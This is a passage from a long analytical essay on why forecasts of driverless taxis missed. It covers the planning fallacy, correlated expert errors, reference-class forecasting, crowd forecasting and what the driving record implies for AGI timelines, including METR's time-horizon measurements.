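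People may also remember earlier delays but explain them away. When students recalled a time they had finished late, they tended to blame causes that were outside their control, temporary and specific to that occasion. Someone who was late because her computer broke may expect to be on time now that it is fixed, although the next delay will probably have a different cause.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Students who mentioned past experience while thinking aloud were not significantly more likely to finish on time. But in a further experiment, the bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues told students to connect relevant experience with their predictions. Starting a forecast from similar past cases applies the same idea.

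The planning fallacy applies to predictions about one's own work. In Buehler and colleagues' last study, people who predicted when somebody else would finish guessed too late. The fallacy should therefore affect the head of a car company far more than a journalist or an economist. Tichy's technology surveys, in which self-rated top experts were the most optimistic, are consistent with this.

### When experts' intuition deserves trust

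Kahneman spent much of his career showing how judgement goes wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgements were right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where their views differed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough that visible signs reliably point to what will happen next, and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers now generally agree that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions like these.

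A nurse on a newborn ward can sense that a baby has an infection before the blood test comes back positive. Sick babies look and behave differently, she has seen many of them, and she soon learns whether she was right. Weather forecasters also have these advantages, and a 1981 review whose abstract appears in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) found them quite well calibrated.

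Someone forecasting the first driverless taxi service has very few regular patterns to learn from. The event happens only once, so no earlier cases can show which signs appear five years beforehand. Some related trends are regular, such as the falling price of computing, but nobody knew how to use them to predict when a car could drive itself around San Francisco.

Feedback is also slow. Over 30 years, a weather forecaster who makes one prediction a day learns from about 11,000 outcomes, while an engineer who makes one five-year forecast after another learns from six, and each may concern a different technology. Some early feedback is misleading too. Kahneman and Klein cite a physician who felt patients' tongues and correctly predicted which of them would develop typhoid, because his unwashed hands were infecting them. Early feedback on self-driving cars was never that misleading, but smooth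 rides and a fourfold improvement in one year of test reports led people to expect faster progress than came.

The engineers did have expertise in other parts of their work. Someone who fixes perception software learns within weeks whether a fix worked, so she probably gets good at estimating how long the next one will take. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some of a profession's tasks but not at others that look similar. According to them, both the professionals and the people watching them have trouble telling where the skill stops. An engineer could easily feel as sure about a four-year forecast for a self-driving car as about a one-month estimate for a bug fix.

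Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. By late 2016, several companies had announced some version of a driverless car for 2021. Their agreement was weak evidence that the date was right, because they were watching the same progress and one another.

Kahneman and Klein wrote about judgements made without calculation. A careful forecaster can calculate, but in 2016 the inputs, such as how quickly reliability doubles, were largely guesses.

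Conditions for forecasting have since improved. Companies now repeatedly open driverless taxi services in new cities, and forecasters learn within months whether they were right. After losing badly on his 2016 bets, Christiano made a forecast in July 2023 about the spread of an existing service and missed by nine months at most. Two forecasts can't show that the better conditions made the difference, but a company's guess about its next city should deserve more trust than its guess about its first.

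### Multiplying the steps

A planner who lists every step and finds each one likely can still be too optimistic about the whole. Suppose someone in 2016 thinks a company needs seven things to open a large driverless taxi service by 2021:

1. The software detects other road users reliably.
2. It predicts what they will do.
3. Sensors become cheap enough.
4. The maps stay up to date.
5. Regulators give permission.
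6. Investors keep paying.
7. Enough passengers want to ride.

She gives each of them an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all seven are in place on time is

0.8^7 ≈ 21%

Someone who judges each step on the list to be probable may conclude that the service will probably open. For the service to have an even chance of opening, each step would need about a 91% chance of success.

But the steps depend on one another. If the software works, investors keep paying and regulators are more willing to give permission. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. These later chances can be much higher than 80%.

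A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the whole problem is manageable, in which case each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a 30% chance that it is much harder, in which case each succeeds 45% of the time. Each step still has an overall chance of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 80%. The chance of all seven is now

0.7 × 0.95^7 + 0.3 × 0.45^7 ≈ 49%

which is more than double the first answer. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%. It could also fall below 21% if the steps competed, for example because money spent on sensors was no longer available for maps.

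Splitting the forecast into more steps can push it too low, and a sceptic could do this deliberately. If she divides each of the seven steps into two, each half should get about 89% to keep the pair at 80%. If she gives each half 80% out of habit, her answer drops from 21% to about 4%, although she has learned nothing new about cars.

Some listed steps may also turn out to be unnecessary. Many people in 2016 would have included "the software resolves every strange situation by itself", but remote assistance allowed companies to open without meeting that condition, so including it would have made the forecast too pessimistic. Leaving out a real requirement makes a forecast too optimistic, and few outsiders at the time would have listed hiring enough remote assistants to cope with a power cut.

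The multiplication is therefore most useful for checking the inference that the whole is nearly certain because every step is likely. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of completing them all can be anywhere from close to zero up to 80%, depending on how the steps are connected, so the multiplication cannot show whether 2021 was a reasonable date.

### Eighteen misses or one

Eighteen of the executives' predictions on Brooks's list have passed their dates, and by his count none came true. That looks like overwhelming evidence of overconfidence. If 80% confidence in each prediction had been justified, and the predictions were independent, the chance of eighteen misses would be 0.2^18, or less than one in a trillion.

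But the predictions were mostly about one technology. If all eighteen depended entirely on whether self-driving software would be good enough by about 2021, the chance of eighteen misses would be 20%, which is unremarkable. The true chance must lie between 20% and the much lower figure for independent predictions.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, measured how far experts' errors go together. He took 40 panels in which 698 experts had estimated quantities in their own fields, such as the size of a volcanic eruption, and compared the estimates with the true values. Two experts on the same panel had errors with an average correlation of 0.39. If n forecasters have errors of the same size and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them gives as much information as

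n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For eighteen people and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.4, and no number of extra people could raise it above 2.6. The correlation was probably higher for executives, who read each other's announcements.

Cooke also found that experts on a panel make similar central guesses, but are much less alike in whether their ranges contain the truth. If executives behaved the same way, one shared misunderstanding would have pushed all their dates in the same direction.

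Even a perfect forecaster can look badly calibrated when the events she forecasts are connected. Suppose she correctly gives a 70% chance to each of ten events that all depend on the same thing. Either all ten will happen or none will, so the observed rate will be 100% or 0% rather than 70%. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

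One person's successive forecasts are better evidence, as long as each comes after the last has failed. When Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, he knew he had missed his 2017 date for complete autonomy. When he promised 500 taxis in Austin by the end of 2025, he knew he had missed both earlier targets. If he was well calibrated and 80% sure each time, given everything he knew by then, the chance of missing all three was 0.2^3, or one in 125. This holds even though the events are related, because he could take the earlier failures into account. But he never gave a probability, and if he was only 50% sure each time, the chance was one in eight. These three are also among his best-known misses, so they make his record look worse than a random sample of his forecasts would.

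### Which errors fit the driving record

The mechanisms predict different patterns.

| Mechanism | Central date | Range | Who should show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overprecision | Early or late | Too narrow | Experts and novices alike |
| Planning fallacy | Too early | Worst case also too early | People forecasting their own projects |
| Treating a list of likely steps as likely overall | Too early | Too little room for delay | Anyone working from a plan |
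| Splitting a forecast into too many steps | Too late | Too little room for success | Mostly sceptics |
| Slow or misleading feedback | Early or late | Stays too narrow | Anyone forecasting a single arrival |

The dates companies gave for their own self-driving cars were nearly all too early, as the planning fallacy predicts. But executives also gained from naming early dates, so the dates alone don't show how much of the error came from bad planning and how much from salesmanship.

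The planning fallacy explains outsiders' errors less well. Christiano had no project of his own, yet in 2016 he was too optimistic, more so than the insiders he consulted. Those insiders, however, were judging the whole industry and not their own company's schedule. Brooks was also judging other people's work, and he predicted that flexible taxi services would arrive years later than they did. His error is consistent with those of the observers in the thesis research, but he is only one person.

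Some confident people were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, which fits overprecision (being too sure of one's estimate) better than a bias towards early dates. The evidence is indirect, because hardly anyone gave a range that could be scored.

Optimism was not the only problem, because stretching every forecast by the same factor would not have corrected most of them. The thesis students' factor of 1.6 would move General Motors' deadline from the end of 2019 to the spring of 2021, still more than a year too early. It would give Lyft until the spring of 2025 to provide most of its rides in autonomous cars, and Lyft would still have missed. Brooks's earliest date for free choice of pick-up and drop-off, 2032, was already too late, and the factor would move it to about 2041.

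## Methods for correcting a forecast, and how well they work

Forecasters can do better than stretch every date by the same factor. They can start from how similar cases turned out, question experts in a more structured way, or combine many people's probabilities and track their accuracy. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from forecasts a few months ahead or from projects with hundreds of precedents, whereas a forecaster in 2016 had to predict self-driving cars years ahead without that many precedents.

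### Starting from past cases

Reference-class forecasting is the usual remedy for the planning fallacy. The forecaster sets aside the project's own plan and takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. Record how far each of them overran its estimate.
3. Arrange the overruns from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable risk, and raise the new estimate by enough to have covered that share of the old projects.

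In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg argues for using the method in transport planning and says that the American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005. His evidence includes 258 projects in 20 countries. On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more.

Britain's Department for Transport turned such data into standard additions to a project's estimated cost.

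| Type of project | Addition for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

A city that estimates a tram line at £100 million should therefore budget £140 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £157 million for a four-in-five chance. A typical bridge overruns much less than a typical railway, but bridge costs vary more, so a cautious planner needs to add almost as much to a bridge's budget.

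After Britain adopted the method, average cost overruns on major projects fell from 38% to 5%. This suggests that the estimates became more accurate, although other changes in the same years could have contributed. It doesn't mean that projects became cheaper, because a larger budget reduces the overrun even if a project costs just as much to build.

Researchers disagree about why projects overrun. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) reports the academic Peter Love's view that Flyvbjerg has "fooled many people" into blaming overruns on delusion or deception. Flyvbjerg replies that research shows the method works. Both could be right, since adding 40% to an estimate helps whatever the cause, provided that new projects overrun as old ones did. But a promoter who knows that officials will add 40% can submit a lower estimate. The UK government's *Updating the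 evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* uses far more data than the original figures did and covers late completion as well as cost.

### A 2016 forecast, rebuilt

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2016 wants to know when anyone will be able to hail a driverless taxi in ten large American cities. She has no database of 258 similar projects, so she has to make her own list. She could reasonably choose technologies that can kill people when they fail, and record how long each took to go from a first convincing demonstration to routine use. The dates below are approximate, and the choice of milestones is debatable.

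| Technology | Demonstration | Routine use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock car brakes | 1970, on a test track | 1978, on sale from Mercedes | 8 |
| Nuclear power | 1942, first chain reaction | 1956, first large British station | 14 |
| Heart transplants | 1967, first operation | 1983, after better drugs against rejection | 16 |
| Airbags | 1973, General Motors trial fleet | 1990, standard in many American cars | 17 |
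| Jet airliners | 1939, first jet flight | 1958, lasting transatlantic service | 19 |
| Driverless city trains | 1962, automatic shuttle in New York | 1983, Lille metro | 21 |
| Automatic aircraft landing | 1937, American military test | 1965, on a passenger flight | 28 |

She counts the wait from DARPA's 2007 contest in Victorville. Nine years have passed without routine use, so she drops the eight-year case and keeps the other six. With so few cases, a sensible rule is to give the kth shortest of n waits a cumulative probability of k/(n + 1). The chance of routine use is then 1/7 by the end of 2021 (14 years after Victorville), 2/7 by 2023 and so on, with a 1/7 chance that the wait is longer than any on the list.

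She then makes three adjustments for what she knows in 2016, all of them guesses. A service in ten cities will take longer than a service in one, so she adds three years. Companies are spending heavily and image recognition has improved very fast, so she takes one year off. Her list contains only technologies that succeeded, so she cuts every probability by 15% of its value to allow for failures like nuclear-powered merchant ships, which had a convincing demonstration in the 1960s but never became common.

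Choosing the starting point also takes judgement. In October 2015 one of Google's prototypes drove a blind man around Austin with nobody else in the car, and she could reasonably call that the first convincing demonstration. The table gives both versions, with straight-line interpolation between cases.

| Ten-city service by the end of | Clock starts in 2007 | Clock starts in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
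| 2023 | 12% | 8% |
| 2026 | 36% | 12% |
| 2030 | 61% | 19% |
| 2037 | 73% | 58% |
| Even odds reached in | Early 2029 | 2036 |

Waymo reached its tenth large city in 2026, whether or not services limited to invited riders count. The central date in the 2007 version was therefore about two and a half years too late, and the one in the 2015 version was about ten years too late. We can also score both versions on whether the service would exist by July 2023, the deadline for Christiano's bets, and by the end of 2026. The 2007 version gives probabilities of 11% and 36%, for an average Brier score of 0.21. The 2015 version scores 0.39. Answering 50% to both questions would have scored 0.25, so the 2007 version did slightly better than that and the 2015 version did much worse.

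Some of the 2007 version's accuracy was also luck, because two errors partly cancelled out. Waymo's first public service opened 13 years after Victorville, sooner than any of the six cases implied, but the spread to ten cities took more than five years instead of three.

The estimate changes again if the forecaster uses technologies that specialists had declared imminent, as people at Google and Ford were doing with driverless cars. Of the 33 technologies from *MIT Technology Review*'s lists that Funk could measure, at most 12 had reached $1 billion in yearly sales 10 to 14 years later, and four had passed $10 billion. For a forecast made in 2016, those figures give driverless cars at most a 36% chance of reaching $1 billion in yearly sales by about 2030, and a 12% chance of passing $10 billion. The lower threshold fits better, because a ten-city service can fall short of even $1 billion.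 At an assumed $20 a ride, Waymo's half a million weekly rides bring in about $520 million a year. Funk also notes that more than 40% of the predictions Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 were later judged successful, so the success rate depends on whose list the forecaster picks and how long she waits before judging it.

Her answer for 2030 can therefore be anything from 12% to 61%, and she could defend each choice. British planners have less freedom because the government fixes the classes and publishes the additions before anyone proposes a particular railway. The list above is also suspect because it was drawn up after the result was known. In 2016, someone who wanted an early date could have filled it with car parts like anti-lock brakes, and a sceptic with cases like automatic landing. The forecaster can limit this problem by fixing her class before she calculates anything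 and showing the results for several others.

### Questioning experts differently

Structured elicitation changes how experts arrive at their forecasts. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021), Savage, Davis and colleagues propose combining the judgements of technical experts with those of people who understand how technologies spread and how governments treat them. In a pilot study, they briefed some forecasters on policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology's future. Those forecasters gave wider ranges than others who received no help.

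The briefings addressed a real gap, since an engineer at Ford in 2016 probably knew more about lidar than about what would make Volkswagen stop paying. But a wider range isn't necessarily a better one. It has to contain the truth more often, and by enough to justify its vagueness. The interval score measures both. For a 90% range, it is

score = width + 20 × (distance by which the outcome misses the range)

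and lower is better. Here are three invented 90% ranges from 2016 for the ten-city service, which arrived in 2026.

| Range | Width in years | Missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 4 | 4 | 84 |
| 2018–2040 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 2018–2100 | 82 | 0 | 82 |

Widening the range from 4 years to 22 helps a lot, but widening it to 82 undoes nearly all the benefit, because someone planning a bus network can hardly use a range that runs to 2100.

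Workshops can also widen experts' ranges. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* collected estimates of environmental risks in New Zealand bays before and after experts met to discuss them, and the ranges were wider afterwards. Like the briefings, this is evidence of lower confidence. Evidence of better calibration would require comparing the ranges with what happened.

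Haran made that comparison for a technique called SPIES (subjective probability interval estimates). The forecaster divides all the possible answers into intervals and gives each a probability, totaling 100%, and the researcher calculates a range from those probabilities. In Haran's experiments, ranges built this way contained the true value more often, and were better calibrated, than ranges people gave directly. People who had used SPIES once also gave better direct ranges on their next question, even if the two questions were unrelated.

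An executive in 2016 could have used this technique by dividing 100% among 2017–2020, 2021–2025, 2026–2030, 2031–2040 and "later or never". She would have had to assign a probability to each of the last two options, which she could ignore when naming a single year. Haran's participants estimated quantities that the researchers could check, so it is only a reasonable guess that the technique helps with dates ten years away.

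Few people check whether expert forecasts of technology come true. Doos, Packer and colleagues (2016), in *Past speculations of the future*, found 15 exercises that had forecast health technologies 3 to 20 years ahead. Thirteen relied wholly or partly on experts. An initial search found only two studies that had tested the accuracy of such forecasts. In one, cancer specialists were good at spotting which new drugs would not matter much but missed 37% of those that hospitals needed guidance on. In the other, 5 of 20 predictions were wrong.

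### Crowds that keep score

On a forecasting site, anyone can give a probability for a stated event and revise it as news comes in. The site combines the answers and scores everyone when the question resolves. Much of the evidence for this approach comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project won. The tournament's questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

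Researchers at the Wharton business school used the project's public site to run two contests about cars, described in two reports both titled *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor and MacDuffie, 2017; Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018). The contests included twelve questions on driverless cars, all with deadlines months away. These four questions show how the crowd's forecasts changed.

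| Event | Early estimate | Later estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google announces public testing before 2017 | 30% to 50% | Fell steadily | No, it came in April 2017 |
| General Motors tests a car in New York before April 2018 | 70% | Near zero | No |
| California gets fewer than ten crash reports in the first half of 2018 | Up to 90% | Near zero | No, it got 26 |
| Waymo launches a public driverless service before July 2018 | 75% | 15% | Yes |

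On six of the eight driverless-car questions in the second contest, the crowd leaned towards optimism in the first half of the forecasting period, and on five of those six it later became more pessimistic. So outsiders who weren't selling cars also started out too hopeful, but they corrected themselves within months. They also corrected upwards in 2016, when they thought Tesla probably wouldn't release software for leaving motorways that year but changed their minds within days of Musk announcing it. Much of this skill is reading the news promptly, which doesn't help much with forecasting an event ten years away.

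The crowd's one clear failure on driverless cars depended on the question's wording. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service open* (2017) counted a service for members of Waymo's early-rider programme and allowed a safety operator on board outside the driver's seat. The question resolved as "yes" in March 2018, so the crowd's 15% forecast scored a poor 0.72. If "open to the public" had meant open to anyone, the answer would have been "no", because Waymo didn't open its service to everyone until October 2020, and the same forecast would have scored 0.02.

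The 15% was also an average of two confident groups. According to Kapoor and colleagues, almost everyone was more than 80% sure of either "yes" or "no", and the average was low because more people said "no". A reader who saw only the average would have wrongly thought the crowd was mildly doubtful.

Some people seem to be consistently good at forecasting. Three of the ten best forecasters in the second contest had also placed in the top ten in the first, although only 143 of nearly 1,600 participants had entered both. Credentials may matter less. UCLA Anderson Review describes a tournament on social trends in which 120 academic teams did worse than the average non-expert prediction on eight of twelve topics.

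Forecasters did better on later questions on the site Metaculus. *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022) asked about a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco in rush hour. The crowd's final forecast of 1% was right, but the answer was obvious by then. A harder question, *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states will Waymo's rider-only* (2024), asked how many states would have the service open to the general public. In November 2024 the median forecast was 4.1, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2.7 to 5.8. The answer was four, as Waymo was open to anyone in Arizona, California, Texas and Georgia by the deadline.

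Only 31 people had forecast on that question, and one accurate forecast proves little, but this one was about as good as a forecast made fourteen months ahead can be. Like Christiano's 2023 forecast, it concerned an existing service.

### Dates that come out too late

A forecaster who has seen many deadlines missed can easily push the next one back too far. In the early 2020s, doubling the predicted wait would have been a natural rule, given how late General Motors and others had been. In July 2023 Christiano expected a ten-city service in two and a half years, and his date was one to nine months too early. If he had doubled the wait, he would have predicted July 2028, which would have been about two years too late.

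Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that technology forecasts in general gave dates that were too late as often as dates that were too early. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but Fye et al. could not explain why from their data.

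In energy, forecasters have usually been too pessimistic. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts against costs observed in 2019. Statistical models did better than experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. A forecaster who corrected for optimism in solar panel forecasts because of the errors about driverless cars would have made those forecasts worse.

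Several companies gave up or suspended their services between 2019 and 2023. If disappointment makes people too pessimistic, forecasts made in those years should have predicted dates that were too late. Few forecasts gave dates, and most of those dates were not too late. In April 2019 Urmson expected deployments of hundreds or perhaps thousands of vehicles within about five years. Fortune (2024) reported that Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week in May 2024. If each car gave as many rides as Waymo's cars did in 2026, that would take about 300 cars, so he was right. Christiano's date was slightly too early.

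This sample is tiny, and it probably leaves out the most pessimistic people, because those who expected the technology to fail seldom named a year. In 2022, for example, Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off, which is too vague to score. Some long-range forecasts from those years also haven't reached their target dates. The clearest late date, Brooks's 2032, was from January 2018, before the worst of the disappointment.

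People can also overcorrect when they describe the present. In a forum discussion titled *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of*, one participant claimed that self-driving cars were at "roughly the same level of deployment as 5 years ago". Another replied that driverless taxi use in California had grown eightfold in one year. The first participant was right that the cars were nowhere near replacing human drivers, but had apparently stopped checking the deployment figures.

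Perrone may turn out to be another case. His December 2024 model suggests that cars able to drive in every environment could be up to several decades away, and that closed industrial sites will get driverless vehicles much sooner. His example figures for reliability were far too pessimistic for city taxis, which is a reason to doubt his long timelines too, but no one will be able to check them for years.

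### What a usable forecast states

The forecaster of 2016 could have written her forecast so that a city planner could act on it and anyone could score it.

| Part | Example from the end of 2016 |
|---|---|
| Resolution criterion | Anyone with the app can hail a taxi with nobody on board responsible for taking over, in ten of the 50 largest US metropolitan areas. Remote assistance is acceptable, but remote driving is not |
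| Operating domain | At least 50 square miles of ordinary streets in each area, day and night, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off. The cars need not use freeways or drive in snow |
| Probabilities | 12% by the end of 2023, 36% by 2026, 61% by 2030, 73% by 2037 |
| Signs that would change it | A public service in one area by 2020 would bring the dates forward. No such service by 2024 would push them back |

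Following the first two rows would have prevented most of the arguments about whether Brooks and the executives were right. It also helps to ask about each company separately, because one can succeed while another fails. Metaculus (2020) does this in a question about when self-driving taxis will be available to its users. In November 2025, the forecast was October 2026 for any service, December 2026 for Waymo and June 2027 for Tesla.

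Giving probabilities for several dates makes a forecast useful for different decisions. A planner deciding whether to build a car park that will take 20 years to pay for itself needs the probability for 2037, while a taxi driver thinking of buying a new car cares about the next five years. People can also score part of the forecast in 2023, long before the last date.

Writing down the signs in advance makes it harder to explain them away later. But the forecaster also has to say how much each sign would change her forecast, and she can get that wrong. When Waymo opened the first service, near Phoenix in October 2020, she would have added her three years for the spread to ten cities. That would have moved her central date from early 2029, which was more than two years too late, to late 2023, which was more than two years too early. She also needed a range for how long the spread would take,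 and in 2020 she had only one city to base it on.

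## What the driving record implies for other AI forecasts

Driverless cars are an obvious comparison for general AI forecasts, because they also had striking early results, heavy investment and confident predictions of when they would arrive. If the comparison is fair, forecasters should push back their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and for transformative AI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. People who reject the comparison think driving is an unusual job and that most office work is easier to automate.

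### Driving as a lower bound

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks argued that a machine with human-level intelligence must be able to drive, because people can, so AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars. Chris Urmson had just said that these cars would be introduced slowly over 30 to 50 years, and Brooks used that forecast to put AGI no earlier than 2049. Eighteen people interviewed for a recent book had expected AGI in 2099 on average, and Brooks thought even that was wildly optimistic.

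The argument holds for a machine that can do everything a person can, because driving is one of those things. The date is much weaker, because Urmson's 30 to 50 years was an estimate of how long self-driving cars would take to spread. That depends on factories and permits as well as software, so it is a poor estimate of when a machine will first be able to drive. A reader pointed out that Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, and Brooks replied that the longer estimate was for Level 5.

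Waymo opened its Phoenix service about a year and a half later. Machines have passed Brooks's lower bound if "able to drive" means driving within a limited operating domain. The bound still applies if the phrase means driving wherever an ordinary person could, because no machine has done that yet.

It does not apply to narrower definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI specialists and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Such a system need not drive, and it would transform the economy even if people still drove themselves in the snow. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would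 agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in that case expected it in 2050.

### Ten steps to 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use driving as evidence in a longer argument. They list ten things that must all happen, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates.

| Step | Probability |
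|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| The systems learn jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Industry makes enough chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not stop progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not stop progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
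| Economic depressions do not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The driving record supports the first estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call driving "child's play" compared with AGI, and note that people have taught even rats and goldfish to drive in a limited way. They list 31 predictions about self-driving cars from 1940 to 2023 and grade 27 of them as overoptimistic. They argue that if such an easy task has taken this long, harder ones will take much longer.

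The goldfish is a bad example because, as Moravec's paradox implies, an animal's ability to learn a task is a poor guide to how easy the task will be to automate.

Some of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's evidence is also out of date. In 2023 they wrote that Waymo had not reached human-level performance after 14 years, and that the companies and investors abandoning the field were best placed to judge it. Waymo's safety record and growth since then show that the investors' pessimism was a poor guide to the market leader's prospects, though a footnote did say that commercial success within the decade would not surprise the two authors. Allyn-Feuer also counts his 2016 prediction as a success. He said that Level 4 cars would not be commercial, or nearly so, by 2021. He was right about the car makers, but Waymo opened its service to the public in October 2020.

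None of this changes the 0.4% estimate much. If the first step were certain, the estimate would rise only to 0.4%/0.6 ≈ 0.7%. If faster learning and good robots were certain too, it would be about 2.8%. The estimate depends mainly on the cost of computing, the supply of chips, and the risk of war or regulation, so arguing that driving is a bad precedent leaves most of the case for it unanswered.

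Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's most useful point about driving is that feedback is slow, and they think the same is true of many important jobs. DeepMind's AlphaZero program played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, because a computer can play and score a game almost for free. A car company has to pay for a fleet and wait for something to go wrong. Programming seems to give fast feedback when automatic tests can check the result, but slow feedback when a fault appears only after customers start using the product.

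### From demonstrations to products

Karpathy thinks the gap he saw between a faultless ride in 2014 and a working taxi service will also appear in software. In October 2025 he told Patel that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, would take about a decade to work like an employee or an intern. He thinks commercial software also needs many nines of reliability, because a mistake in it can open a security hole and leak the personal details of millions of people.

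Patel raised the usual objection that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, and a coding agent that had to match that would be much harder to release. But he also noted that an agent writes code constantly, so it would produce seven years' worth of human output in far less time. Even a very low error rate per line could then cause frequent failures.

Patel offered two other reasons to expect faster progress. A car's software has to respond almost instantly, which limits how large its model can be, and another copy of a model costs much less than another car. Karpathy largely agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. But he expected office software to have its own versions of remote assistants, insurance disputes and the traffic cones people put on Waymos.

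Karpathy's ten-year forecast is only about a year old, so nobody can judge its accuracy yet. He described it as an intuition based on 15 years of watching predictions in the field. His remark that driverless deployments were "pretty minimal" is already dated, because Waymo has expanded so much since then.

### How driving differs from other work

Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless taxis, warned in July 2023 against drawing broad conclusions from them. He argued that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the job is mainly to avoid failing in the rare hard ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can think, write tests and correct their work. He added that in many jobs the exceptional moments are chances to do something very well, and missing one is not a disaster.

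| Feature | Driving a taxi | Writing software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | Possible injury or death, immediately | Usually a bug that someone can fix, occasionally a serious leak or outage |
| Time to react | Often a second or two | Minutes to days |
| Chance to check and retry | Almost none once the car has moved | Plenty before release, less afterwards |
| Tolerance for partial automation | Low, since a supervising driver works the whole trip | High, since an engineer can keep the good parts |
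| Limits on onboard computing | The model must fit in the car and answer at once | The model can run in a data centre and take its time |
| Regulation | Permits, recalls and local bans | Little before release, except in fields such as medicine and aviation |

Partial automation probably makes the biggest difference. Suppose a programming task takes an engineer four hours, an AI agent gets it right half the time, and checking its work takes half an hour. If she redoes the failures herself, the task takes her an average of

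0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours

and she saves more than a third of her time with a tool that fails every other attempt. A taxi company saves nothing on wages with a car that needs a driver to supervise it, even if the driver takes over only once a week.

Karpathy worries about mistakes that the engineer doesn't notice. If she misses one in ten of the agent's failures, and each missed failure later takes C hours to repair, the average time becomes 2.3 + 0.05C hours. The agent is then worth using only if C is less than 34. A mistake in an internal report may take less time than that to repair, but a leak of customers' data would take far more.

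The driving record is a better precedent for when companies will let AI work with nobody checking it than for when AI tools will become useful to professionals who check the output. It is a poor precedent for those tools because they resemble driver assistance, which arrived years before driverless taxis. Transformative AI requires unchecked work in nearly every occupation, including nursing and surgery, which share many of driving's difficulties.

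Given Moravec's paradox, Christiano also thinks driving could easily be at least as hard for machines as being an engineer or a scientist. If so, slow progress on cars is no reason to expect even slower progress on software.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found some evidence for this. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. In software, mathematics and science questions, that length was doubling every two to six months. For Tesla's driver assistance, where an hour's driving without a disengagement counts as an hour-long task, it was doubling about every 20 months. But the driving figures came from surveys and apps used by Tesla owners, who may avoid difficult roads. METR also thinks that Waymo is probably far ahead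 of Tesla but publishes no usable data, so the slow rate may reflect Tesla's system more than automated driving in general.

Christiano's last argument is that the specialists he knew in the driving industry were more doubtful about self-driving than he was, whereas the AGI researchers he most respected thought his 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033 was too low. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon.

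This contrast is weaker than it looks, because plenty of driving insiders, including Urmson, named early dates, and Christiano chose which AI researchers to count. AGI researchers are also a self-selected group, and the broader panel's median of 2050 is much later than 2033. Christiano does accept one lesson from the cars, that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is bigger than test scores would lead people to expect, in driving and in machine learning generally.

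### Success half the time and four times in five

METR's measurements give a rough idea of the size of that gap. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, to establish how long each takes. METR then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

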